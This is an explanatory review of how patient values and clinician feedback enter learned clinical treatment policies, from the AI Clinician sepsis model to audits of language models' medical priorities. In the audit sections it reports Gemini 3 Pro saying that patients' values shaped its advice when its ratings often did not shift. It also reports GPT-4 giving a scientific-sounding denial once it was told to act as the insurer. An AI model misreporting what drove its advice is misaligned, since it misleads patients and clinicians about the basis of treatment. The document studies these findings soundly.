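# Human feedback in clinical decision support: building patient values and clinician judgement into learned treatment policies

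## Learned treatment policies and the points where people can correct them

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that give clinicians information or advice about a particular patient. Many do one narrow job, such as warning that two drugs interact. Others recommend treatment repeatedly as an illness develops, such as starting a drug, then raising the dose that night, then stopping it the next day. These systems follow a treatment policy, a rule that maps the facts about a patient at each decision point to a recommended treatment. Statisticians call a policy with several decision points a dynamic treatment regime.

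Many hospital protocols are treatment policies that doctors wrote by hand. Researchers have also used computers to learn policies from medical records, often by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward over a sequence of decisions. The reward is a number that scores a step or an outcome. Someone has to choose the reward or how to derive it, and that choice defines good care for the system.

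### The AI Clinician

The best-known example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs. WHO's *Sepsis* (2024), using data published in 2020, reports 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths worldwide, a fifth of all deaths. Besides fighting the infection, doctors have to keep the patient's blood pressure up with intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors. Too little of either can leave the organs short of blood, but excess fluid builds up in the body and vasopressors can harm the heart and circulation.

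Nobody has settled the right balance. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes international guidelines, suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours when blood flow to the organs is poor. If blood flow is still poor after that, it accepts either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, based on low-certainty evidence.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built a model, the AI Clinician, from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston teaching hospital. They used four-fifths of the admissions for training and the rest to choose among 500 candidate models.

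A state is the model's description of a patient at one moment. Komorowski and colleagues took 48 variables for each patient, including age, vital signs, laboratory values and drugs already given, and summarised them every four hours over a period of up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. A clustering program then sorted these summaries into 750 groups by similarity, and each group is a state. Two more states mark the end of the record, one for death and one for discharge. The policy cannot take into account anything the variables leave out, and the kinds of variable that the researchers list do not include the patient's wishes.

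An action is what the clinician does next. The AI Clinician combines five dose levels of fluid with five of vasopressor, which gives 25 possible actions. The lowest level of each is no dose, and the other four are quartiles of the nonzero doses clinicians had given. For fluids, these four levels range from 1–50 mL to more than 530 mL over four hours. The policy does not cover antibiotics, ventilation or any other part of sepsis care.

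The four-hour step is long for a condition that can change in minutes. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, defends it as an initial trade-off between the data available and the ability to follow sudden changes. The choice of step length also affects which treatments a model recommends. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained a similar sepsis model with one-hour and four-hour steps, and the longer steps made it recommend vasopressors 40% more often.

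The model receives a reward of +100 if a patient is alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if the patient has died. It receives no reward for anything that happens in between. A discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the reward by 1% for every step of delay, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 90% of its full value.

From these pieces comes the Q-value, the total reward expected if a given treatment is chosen now and the policy is followed afterwards. For state s and action a it is

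Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + 0.99 r₂ + 0.99² r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the one after, and so on. In the AI Clinician every term except the last is zero. Suppose that 80% of the patients in some state survive if they get a certain pair of doses now and the policy's doses afterwards. Leaving the discount aside, the Q-value of that pair is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. At 90% survival it would be 80. With this reward, then, a Q-value is a survival probability in other units.

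To calculate the Q-values, Komorowski and colleagues first counted how often each action in each state had led to each following state. They dropped any transition that appeared fewer than five times, so that the model could not recommend actions clinicians had rarely taken. Then they ran policy iteration, which starts from a random policy, calculates the value of every state under it, switches each state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The result is a table with 750 rows, each containing one recommended pair of doses. When the researchers applied it to records from 128 other hospitals, it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in actual care, and less fluid on average than patients had received.

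All of these methods learn offline, from records of past care, without trying treatments on patients. That is the safe way to begin, but it limits the model to what the records can show. To test this limit, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained 81 models on the records of 33,779 intensive-care patients. The models predicted how disease severity would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours, some with the doses as input and some without. The predictions were almost equally good either way. Clinicians did vary in the doses they gave, but the variation had little detectable connection to what happened next. Park and colleagues concede that a better model might have found one. If there is none to find, an offline method has very little basis for ranking one dose above another.

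In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. But hospital studies of it have followed.

### Why the reward decides the policy

Policy iteration picks the action with the highest Q-value, and Q-values are sums of rewards. The likely results of each treatment are estimated from the records, but only the reward determines which of those results is better.

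In an invented example, patients in a given state have a 90% chance of survival with treatment X and spend an average of six days on organ support (a ventilator, dialysis or vasopressors). With treatment Y, they have an 89% chance of survival and spend two days. Under the AI Clinician's reward, which places survival and death 200 points apart, X scores 80 and Y scores 78, so the policy recommends X for everyone in that state. If the reward also subtracted one point for each day on organ support, X would score 74 and Y would score 76, and the policy would recommend Y. The treatments tie when the penalty is half a point per day, which is equivalent to a quarter of a percentage point in the chance of survival. Hospital records can't establish whether a day on a ventilator should count for more or less than that, and patients may well differ. A survival-only reward nevertheless sets the penalty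 at zero.

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of survival rewards in general. Two survivors can differ greatly in their complications and in how far they recover, but a reward with only two values gives them the same score.

There is still a serious case for rewarding survival. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues point to trials in which treatment aimed at short-term targets, such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels, led to worse survival. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, suggest that a model given a point whenever mean blood pressure lies between 70 and 80 will probably learn to favour whatever pushes the reading up. Komorowski and colleagues conclude that they should reward 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients". The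 trials support the case against short-term targets, but they do not establish what matters to patients, and patients can answer that question themselves.

Other researchers have chosen different rewards. For the survival rewards in their comparisons, Xu and colleagues count survival to discharge from intensive care rather than survival to 90 days, because they think a model should be judged only on outcomes it can control. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a running reward derived from the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. Each choice has a rationale, but they do not all favour the same policy.

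Lu and colleagues tested how much the choice of reward affects the policy by keeping their learning method fixed and changing the reward. One version rewarded any improvement, at every step, in the patient's predicted chance of surviving 30 days. The others combined survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, in varying proportions. These longer-term rewards all produced more aggressive policies, and at one setting the model recommended the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time. Some of this may be noise, since the policies trained on longer-term rewards also varied more when only the random starting point changed.

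Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, added an explicit safety penalty to the AI Clinician's reward. They defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure, and subtracted 30 points for each one. They chose 30 by trial and error, to make the penalty large enough to change the policy. On the AI Clinician's scale, this makes one hazardous decision as bad as a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. The retrained model recommended more low-dose vasopressor. Across 984,269 decision points, retraining modestly reduced the number of hazardous recommendations, from 20,079 to 18,929. Clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions at the same points.

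Tan and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They trained sepsis policies with the same algorithm and settings under four rewards: survival alone, two formulas that add physiological scores to survival, and a reward learned from judgements of discharge summaries. They then examined how patients fared when doctors departed from each policy. Departing from the learned-reward policy was associated with about the same increase in deaths as departing from the survival-only policy, but with a larger loss of days alive without organ support and heavier use of both drugs. These are associations in past records, so even after adjustment for how ill the patients were, they cannot prove that following the policy would help patients. They suggest that policies can look similar on mortality but differ in the treatment patients undergo.

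### From comparisons to scores

Few people could say how many points a day on a ventilator should cost. Most clinicians could look at two patients' records, though, and say which of them had the better course. The Bradley-Terry model turns judgements of that kind into numerical scores. It gives each item a score and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

where P is the probability that a judge prefers A, and exp is the exponential function. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1 / 1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of −1 gives 27%.

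Only the differences between scores matter. Adding ten to every score leaves those differences unchanged, so a score has no meaning on its own, and a score of zero does not indicate a neutral outcome.

In practice, the scores are unknown, so a computer searches for the ones that make the recorded judgements most probable. If 73 of 100 judges prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1. If B beats C by the same margin, the model predicts that 88% will prefer A to C, which can be checked by asking judges to compare them. When every judge prefers A to B, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so methods of this type usually add a penalty that keeps the scores small.

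Learning a treatment policy from the scores requires one more assumption. Tan and colleagues assume that the score of a patient's whole course is the sum of rewards earned at each step, and they fit those rewards so that the totals agree with the judgements. The fitted rewards can then replace +100 and −100.

### Where people can enter

Comparisons of past care are only one way in. The table sets out six kinds of feedback that patients and clinicians can give.

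| Feedback | Who gives it | When | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on outcomes | Patients, or clinicians and developers on their behalf | Before training, or at the consultation | The reward |
| Judgements of past care | Clinicians reading records | Before training | The reward, through a model such as Bradley-Terry |
| Recorded treatment choices | Clinicians, in the course of ordinary work | Already in the records | The reward that researchers infer, or the range of actions they allow |
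| Overrides | The treating clinician | During use | This patient's treatment, and the policy if developers retrain it |
| Choice among several options | Clinician and patient | At the decision | This patient's treatment |
| Annotations used in testing | Clinicians, preferably not the designers | After training, before use | The estimate of how good the policy is |

The timing of a correction greatly affects how many patients it reaches. A new outcome weight can alter the recommendation for every future patient, whereas an override changes one dose for one patient. The system will make the same recommendation for the next similar patient unless someone collects the overrides and learns from them.

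Clinicians' recorded choices are the easiest feedback to obtain, because the hospital already has them, but the hardest to interpret, because nobody asked the clinicians for their reasons. The AI Clinician uses these records cautiously, to learn how patients responded and to rule out rare actions. Inverse reinforcement learning goes further and infers the reward that clinicians seem to have been pursuing. Tan and colleagues point out that its classic form assumes the clinicians' decisions were close to the best possible, whereas Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician because they believed many clinicians' decisions fell short of that.

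*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, describes a difficulty with overrides. A system meant to improve on current care must sometimes disagree with clinicians, and the doctor must then work out whether the unfamiliar dose is an improvement or a mistake, perhaps without an explanation. A rejected recommendation may therefore be evidence that the policy was wrong, that the doctor was wrong, or that the state left out something about the patient.

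One reason to offer several options is that Lu and colleagues, repeating training with only the random start changed, got policies with similar estimated values but noticeably different vasopressor doses. The method gave no way to identify the best one. When this happens, a single "optimal" dose on the screen is an arbitrary choice, so the clinician and patient may as well choose among the options themselves.

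At the testing stage, experts may mark a recommendation as dangerous or estimate what would have happened to a patient under a treatment the patient never received (a counterfactual annotation). It matters whether the same judgements were already used in training. Festor and colleagues used their four hazardous scenarios both to penalise the model and to evaluate the retrained version, so the improvement they report covers only the mistakes they had trained it to avoid. Hazards outside those scenarios could have become more common without being counted.

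## Finding out whose values a recommendation already contains

The AI Clinician's reward is written down, so anyone can see that it counts survival but not comfort. Many other systems have no explicit reward. Their priorities come from the examples experts trained them on, the outcome used to rank their results, and instructions a hospital or insurer adds later. Builders who want to add patients' values to a system first need to know which values it already contains.

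### The argument over Watson for Oncology

Ethicists first argued over this in connection with IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system trained by oncologists at a New York cancer centre. It extracted facts from a patient's record and listed treatments in three groups: green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for not recommended. It ranked them by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer coming back.

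McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objected that any such ranking depends on a judgement about what matters. One patient with terminal cancer may want more chemotherapy while another would rather be comfortable, but Watson ranked the options the same way for both. The screen didn't show that the ranking depended on a value judgement, so doctors and patients might mistake the top option for the medically correct answer. Medicine had spent decades moving from "doctor knows best" towards shared decision-making, in which the patient's aims help determine treatment. McDougall feared that fixed, hidden values would push it back towards paternalism, with the computer deciding instead of the doctor.

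McDougall thinks the patient's values should determine the ranking. Doctor and patient can still discuss the list afterwards, but she thinks that is too late. She calls for "value-flexible" systems, which would rank treatments by each patient's aims. She also accepts that doctors often fail to involve patients, and thinks a system that prompted them to discuss aims could help.

McDougall describes Watson's built-in value as maximising lifespan. That is generous, since a drug can delay a relapse without lengthening life, so even a patient who cared only about living longer could have got the wrong ranking.

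Di Nucci's reply, *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, appeared the same year. He complains that McDougall makes Watson sound more threatening by calling it artificial intelligence when it is only machine learning. The name matters little here, because a ranking by disease-free survival favours the same patients whatever the software is called. Di Nucci also argues that learning systems are better placed than overworked oncologists to take account of individual values, so it is a mistake to generalise from one version of one product. But this is a claim about what such systems could do, and McDougall wants them to do it. In her rejoinder, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) pointed out that she had written about opportunities as well as risks.

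Di Nucci's remaining objection is stronger. He says that Watson gives advice while the doctor and patient make the decision, and that respect for autonomy entitles patients to take part in the decision but not in preparing the evidence. Human doctors also present options in order of preference. But a green, amber or red label is more than evidence. As *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* points out, chemotherapy regimens can trade length of life against comfort, so sorting them into recommended and not recommended is already a value-laden decision. A plain table of each drug's expected benefits and side effects would fit Di Nucci's description much better.

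He ends with the opposite worry, that including the patient's point of view could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This matters because a doctor who sees treatment B at the top needs to know whether it is there because it works better or because of the patient's preferences. One solution is to show the medical estimates separately from the preferences and the resulting order.

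In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes suggest getting evidence on the question by measuring value-congruence, the degree to which the treatment chosen matches the patient's values. The measure comes from research on patient decision aids, which are materials that explain the options and help patients work out what matters to them. A hospital could measure value-congruence with and without the system. It should ask patients about their values before they see any ranking, because the ranking may influence their answers.

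Evaluations of Watson mostly measured how often it agreed with doctors. In *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela cite an early Indian study that found 96.4% agreement for lung cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer. They note that such studies counted a match if the doctors' choice appeared anywhere in Watson's green or amber group. A systematic review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, covers 26 studies of Watson, with agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was generally lower for older patients and advanced disease. Living longer and living comfortably often conflict for these patients, so differing values may explain some of the gap, but so may the evidence or the local supply of drugs. Even high agreement wouldn't show that Watson's recommendations reflect patients' values, because Watson and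 the doctors could both be putting survival ahead of what the patient wants.

### The growth-hormone case

Watson's promise in cancer care had faltered by the time Scientific American published *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The same question now applies to large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce new text.

Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, show that value judgements enter far simpler tools too. Doctors use an equation to estimate kidney function from a blood test, and use the result to help decide who can have a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate if the patient was Black, which brought it closer to the measured value. Hospitals objected that the adjustment could delay transplants for Black patients, and a national task force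 recommended a version without race that balanced accuracy against equity, a choice that could not be made on statistical grounds alone.

Values can enter a language model at more stages. The developer chooses the training text, pays people to write and rank answers, and then adjusts the model to produce the kind of answers those people prefer. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model of this type. Whoever deploys the model can then add instructions.

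To show how instructions can change a recommendation, Yu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy at the 10th percentile for height. His growth hormone had peaked at 8 ng/mL in a stimulation test, below the usual American threshold of 10 but above the 7 that many other countries use. His short stature had no known cause. GPT-4 recommended growth hormone when prompted to respond as a paediatric endocrinologist, but denied treatment and gave a scientific rationale when prompted to respond as the insurer's representative.

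This example is weaker evidence than some retellings suggest. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes GPT-4 as assessing the case from each perspective, but only the insurer prompt left the answer open. The physician prompt told GPT-4 to write a request for approval, which determined its conclusion. The example does show that a sentence from whoever runs the system can reverse the advice while the letter still sounds scientific. It provides little evidence of which treatment GPT-4 would favour without an assigned role.

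Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, one of Yu's co-authors, later compared three models with his own judgement on 200 pairs of simulated patients. According to Harvard Magazine, the models agreed with him much less often when both patients had urgent needs, and GPT-4 sometimes gave contradictory answers. Showing the models examples of his decisions made GPT-4 agree with him more and Anthropic's Claude agree with him less. One doctor's judgement is a weak standard, though, and these models are now several generations old.

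### Recovering a model's priorities from its choices

Kohane and a larger group have since produced a much better audit. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. They describe the options using four principles from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). The principles are deliberately unranked. In one case, the doctor must decide whether to hold a patient involuntarily during a psychiatric emergency. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

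A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 candidates they reviewed. Every case states what the patient or the patient's representative wants.

For each principle, an option gets +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's number from the first's gives a difference, Δ, between −2 and 2. The method then finds the weights, w, that best explain the choices across all 50 cases:

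log-odds of choosing option 1 = w(autonomy) × Δ(autonomy) + w(beneficence) × Δ(beneficence) + …

with one term for each principle. This is the Bradley-Terry model again. The log-odds is the gap between two scores, and each option's score comes from the principles it promotes or violates.

In an invented case, the first option is worse for autonomy (Δ = −2), better for beneficence and nonmaleficence (Δ = 1 each) and neutral for justice. A decision-maker with weights of 0.8 for autonomy, 0.5 for beneficence and 0.3 for nonmaleficence has log-odds of −1.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.8 and chooses the first option 31% of the time. If the autonomy weight were 0.2, the log-odds would be +0.4 and the decision-maker would choose that option 60% of the time. A final step converts the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

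Twenty-five physicians in the United States answered each case once. Twelve language models answered each case ten times, at a setting that allows their answers to vary. The physicians disagreed widely, splitting about 18 to 7 in the median case. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The typical model, by contrast, gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians.

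That comparison is imperfect because nobody asked the physicians the same question ten times, and each of them might have been just as consistent. Patients who see different doctors or get a second opinion encounter different priorities. The worry is that if a hospital uses the same model for everyone, all its patients will get one set of priorities, however reasonable.

Most of the models had reasonable values by the panel's standard, with eight of the twelve no further from the pooled physicians than individual physicians usually are. The four outliers, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, each gave autonomy a share of 6.1% to 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the pooled physicians. The panel was a small convenience sample, mainly from academic hospitals, and nobody on it took part as a patient, so closeness to it is only limited evidence that a model's values are reasonable.

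The models' written explanations showed little of these priorities. On average they mentioned 86% of the principles at stake, counting both sides of each dilemma equally, before giving the usual answer. Someone who read a few of them might well conclude that the model had no fixed priorities.

Chandak and colleagues also tested three models with altered cases. Rerunning the original cases changed 3% of decisions, rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9%, and reversing the meaning of those sentences changed 23%. The models were therefore responding to what those sentences meant, although more than three-quarters of their decisions stayed the same. Some of those decisions were right not to change, because other considerations in the case could outweigh the reversed one.

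The scoring of the options is the least secure part of the method. When eight physicians rescored them without seeing the original scores, pairs of physicians agreed only 59% of the time. With the new scores, the order of models by distance from the physicians changed little, but only six of the twelve models kept the same top principle. The audit is therefore safer for spotting unusual models than for claiming that justice is a particular model's top principle.

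### Whether a patient's statement changes the advice

A model's default matters less if patients can shift it by saying what they want. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four models on two cases drawn from the notes of American Medicaid patients, one on chemotherapy and the other with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case had 13 versions, one with no stated preference and one for each of twelve preference statements in six opposing pairs, which made 104 trials in all.

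| Subject of the statement | One version | The opposite version | Expected effect on how aggressive treatment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length or quality of life | Quality matters more | Live as long as possible, despite side effects | Less, then more |
| Risk | The safest option, even if it helps less | Higher risk for a chance of a better result | Less, then more |
| Cost | Cheaper options where reasonable | Cost is no concern | Less, then more |
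| Type of treatment | Natural and non-drug approaches first | Conventional medical treatment | Less, then more |
| Control | Hear every option and decide | Let the doctor decide | None |
| Burden | A simple plan that fits around work and caring | A complex plan is manageable | None |

The models rated the aggressiveness of their own recommendations from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, averaged 3.0. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 2.0. Adding a statement moved the rating by an average of 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1, with the others in between. That is 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. (Basu's text also gives 3% to 7%, which does not fit the paper's own index.)

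All four models marked the patient's values as acknowledged in 100% of the trials that included a statement of those values. This is weak evidence that the values affected the recommendations, because the instructions told the models to take account of stated preferences, and each model filled in the true-or-false answer itself. Comparing these answers with the models' ratings is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro's answers always indicated that the patient's values had influenced its recommendation, but its rating moved in the expected direction for only five of the eight statements that should have changed it, compared with all eight for DeepSeek-R1.

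The small average shift does not prove that the models neglected patients. The average includes the four statements that Basu did not expect to affect aggressiveness, and a model whose initial rating is 2 can lower it by only one point. The test used only two cases, each run once per statement. A model could also change its rating without changing the treatment, or change the treatment without changing its rating.

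Basu then tried six changes to the procedure on GPT-5.2, using the chest-discomfort case. Having the model score each treatment against several criteria raised the number of statements with the expected effect from four out of eight to five, as did having it state its default leanings before making a recommendation. Asking it to list the patient's values first slightly reduced the average shift. Giving it worked examples, or asking it to explain what it would recommend for a patient with opposite values, produced larger shifts but did not improve their direction. A second pass by an "ethics auditor" changed nothing because the procedure never fed the auditor's suggestions back into the recommendation. None of the six effects was statistically significant, so at most they suggest which changes are worth testing properly.

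### The "Values In the Model" label

This kind of data could go on a label. The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* introduces a proposal by Kohane and others in the Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare project for a "Values In the Model" label, similar to the nutrition label on food. It would show users, for example, whether a system favours saving money, aggressive treatment or patient autonomy. It would also separate allocative values, which concern resources and business models, from the values that govern an individual's care.

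Developers would supply some of the information for a label, such as whether they had tuned the system to suit a particular payment scheme. The rest would come from running the system on a large library of dilemmas that patients, clinicians, insurers and others had also answered. The label might then show that the system's answers match those of most insurers but not those of most patients. This disclosure would be separate from whatever the law requires.

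The 2026 audits suggest some difficulties with labelling a system's values. Basu argues that labels must be specific to each branch of medicine, because GPT-5.2 scored 4 on the heart case and 3 on the cancer case. With only one case from each branch, that difference may reflect the two patients, so a useful label would need many cases per branch. It would also need a date and a version number. Developers can train later models on published dilemmas, intentionally or not, so somebody has to keep writing new ones. A model's ranking of abstract principles can also change with the person scoring the options, so a label would be better if it reported behaviour, such as how often the system recommended what the patient had asked for.

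### Running an audit

A hospital can do much of this itself. For a policy like the AI Clinician, it can read the values from the reward and then check the list of inputs. If the inputs include nothing about what the patient wants, nothing the patient says about their wishes can change the recommended dose. Methods that compute with patients' own weights can make the recommendation depend on their preferences, but the hospital should first record whose values the policy already contains.

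If a system accepts preferences, as free text or as settings, the hospital can test it by holding the medical facts fixed and varying the stated values.

1. Collect cases with at least two medically acceptable treatments, and have patients as well as clinicians review them. Include a few with only one effective treatment, to check that a preference never leads the system to present an ineffective one as effective.
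2. Write opposing statements like those in the table, plus a version with no preference. Before running anything, have the reviewers record how each statement should change the recommendation, if at all.
3. Change only the statement. Keep the facts, the instructions and the version of the system the same, and use the instructions that staff will use in practice. Run every version several times and try some rewordings, to learn how often the answer changes for no good reason.
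4. Record the treatment, the dose and the order of the options. Ask clinicians who cannot see the statement to judge whether the treatment changed and in which direction. Don't rely on the system's own account of what influenced it.
5. Remove the statement and vary the role in the instructions, for instance from physician to insurer. If the recommendation changes, the person who writes the instructions has a say in the treatment.
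6. Repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the system or anyone edits its instructions.

Suppose a hospital runs 40 cases through the system twice, once for a patient who wants to live as long as possible and once for a patient who wants the fewest side effects. Reviewers expected different treatments in 30 of the cases, but the system's recommendations differed in only 14. In at least 16 cases, it recommended the same treatment for both patients when it should not have. If that treatment was nearly always the one that offered the longest life, the system has a built-in preference for survival that the second patient's request did not override in those cases.

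## Asking patients what matters and weighting outcomes accordingly

If an audit shows that a system favours longer survival whatever the patient asks for, its builders have to include the patient's priorities in the calculation that ranks treatments, as McDougall wanted for Watson. They usually do this with a preference weight, a number for how much one outcome matters to the patient relative to another, such as pain relief relative to freedom from side effects.

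Clinicians' comparisons of past care, like those Tan and colleagues used, can't provide this number because they produce the same reward for every patient. Patients can't easily make such comparisons either. As Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, each patient experiences only one course of treatment. Statisticians therefore ask patients about outcomes instead.

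### From answers to a weight

Most patients can say whether they would put up with drowsiness in order to sleep through the night, and a statistical model can use many such answers to estimate the weight to put on relief. Asking each patient for that weight directly would be the simplest approach, but Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in a lecture on these methods, call it unfeasible without special training. Few people know whether relief makes up 60% or 70% of what they want from a drug.

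Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, introduced the approach for a single choice between two treatments. Their application was schizophrenia, where antipsychotic drugs can control symptoms but often have heavy side effects. They treat the preference as latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly but it affects the answers people give. For a yes-or-no question, the model is

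log-odds of "yes" = α₀ + α₁H

where H is the patient's preference, α₀ reflects how readily people say yes to this question, and α₁ reflects how strongly the answer depends on the preference. A high H means that the patient cares more about relief.

Questions differ greatly in how much they reveal. Zhong and Wang (2026) invented a ten-item questionnaire for their simulations in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*. On its weakest item, 64% of patients with H = 1 and 56% of patients with H = −1 say yes, so the answer barely distinguishes the two groups. On its strongest item, the figures are 99% and 16%.

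The preferences and the α values are both unknown at first, so the program starts with an estimate of the preferences, finds the α values that best fit the answers, uses them to revise the preferences, and repeats until the estimates barely change. For each patient, it produces a range of plausible values of H, which narrows as the patient answers more questions.

Zhong and Wang then convert H to a weight between 0 and 1 using Φ(H), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below H. An H of 0 gives a weight of 0.5 on relief, an H of 1 gives 0.84 and an H of −1 gives 0.16. The other outcome gets the remainder. For three or more outcomes, Zitovsky and colleagues use a formula that turns several latent numbers into weights that add up to 1.

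This last step has a weakness that is easy to miss. The answers show which patients care more about relief than others do, but not how much anyone cares. Suppose that nearly every patient in a study puts relief far ahead of side effects. A model that is free to choose α₀ can explain all the yeses by treating the questions as easy to agree with. It will still place the average patient at H = 0, with a weight of one half. (Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero either.)

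The weights have to be tied to real amounts of relief and harm. Researchers can do this by having patients choose between stated quantities, or by using patients' satisfaction with measured results, which Zitovsky and colleagues include in their model. A questionnaire made up only of agree-or-disagree statements doesn't provide this link, so developers who use one should check the weights against a few explicit trade-offs before they affect a prescription.

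### Two drugs and one more question

Suppose a strong painkiller scores 0.8 on relief and 0.3 on tolerability, and a mild one scores 0.6 and 0.7. The scores are invented, and higher is better on both. With a weight of w on relief, each drug's overall score is w times its relief plus (1 − w) times its tolerability:

strong drug: 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.5w

mild drug: 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.1w

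The two drugs are equal when w is 2/3. A patient who gives relief more than twice the weight of tolerability should have the strong drug, and one who gives it less than twice the weight should have the mild one.

Now suppose a patient's answers leave weights of 0.9 and 0.3 equally likely. At the average weight of 0.6, the strong drug scores 0.60 and the mild drug 0.64, so the mild drug is the better choice. If the doctor knew the weight, the patient would get the strong drug at 0.9, for a score of 0.75, or the mild drug at 0.3, for a score of 0.67, which averages 0.71. One more question could therefore raise the expected score by up to 0.07.

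A question achieves the full gain only if the answer reveals the patient's weight with certainty. A question that points to the right weight 80% of the time raises the expected score to about 0.67, roughly half the possible gain. One that is right 60% of the time adds nothing, because neither answer would move the average weight past 2/3 and the patient would get the mild drug anyway. Long questionnaires tire people who are ill, so designers should calculate the expected gain before adding questions.

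Even when no more questions can be asked, what is known can be used in different ways. Zitovsky and colleagues describe three policies, which can lead to different treatments. Suppose the weight is 0.9 with a probability of 55% and 0.3 with a probability of 45%.

- The mean policy uses the average weight, 0.63, and recommends the mild drug.
- The modal policy recommends whatever is best for the larger share of the possibilities, here the strong drug.
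- The robust policy looks at each drug's worst score over the plausible weights. That is 0.45 for the strong drug and 0.61 for the mild one, so it recommends the mild drug.

Zitovsky and colleagues suggest the modal policy when preferences are very uncertain and the aim is to suit as many patients as possible. But this policy doesn't account for how much the other patients lose. In this case, the loss is 0.22 from wrongly giving the strong drug and 0.14 from wrongly giving the mild one, so a 55% majority is a poor reason to choose the strong drug. The robust policy makes more sense where a bad mismatch would do serious harm, although its guarantee fails if the preference model is wrong.

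A hospital may not want to run any of this during a consultation. *Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* describes a simpler arrangement, in which developers estimate a rule for each of a set of weights beforehand and the clinic uses the one whose weight is nearest to the patient's. Rounding the weight in this way lowers the score only slightly. For example, a patient with a weight of 0.66 should get the mild drug, and a system that rounds to 0.7 will recommend the strong one, but the difference in score is only 0.004.

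### Working backwards from the last stage

When an illness has several decision points, the value of the first treatment depends on what comes later, so Q-learning starts with the last decision.

1. For each treatment available at the last stage, estimate the outcomes separately, given everything known about the patient by then.
2. Multiply the estimated outcomes by the patient's weights, add them up, and choose the treatment with the highest total.
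3. Record that total as the value the patient can expect on reaching the last stage.
4. Go back one stage. Fit a model that predicts the recorded value from the treatment given at this earlier stage, and choose the treatment with the highest prediction. Repeat until the first stage.

Suppose a patient with back pain can start with injections or exercise. After injections, the best next treatment is worth 0.75 to 40% of similar patients and 0.55 to the other 60%, an average of 0.63. After exercise, it is worth 0.66 to everyone. The policy therefore starts with exercise, even though some patients would have done better with injections. Changing the weights changes all of these values and may change the first choice.

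Step 2 multiplies an average weight by an average outcome, which is valid only under an assumption about how preferences and outcomes are related. That assumption is the one most likely to fail in a clinic, but it is convenient because it lets one team model preferences while another models outcomes.

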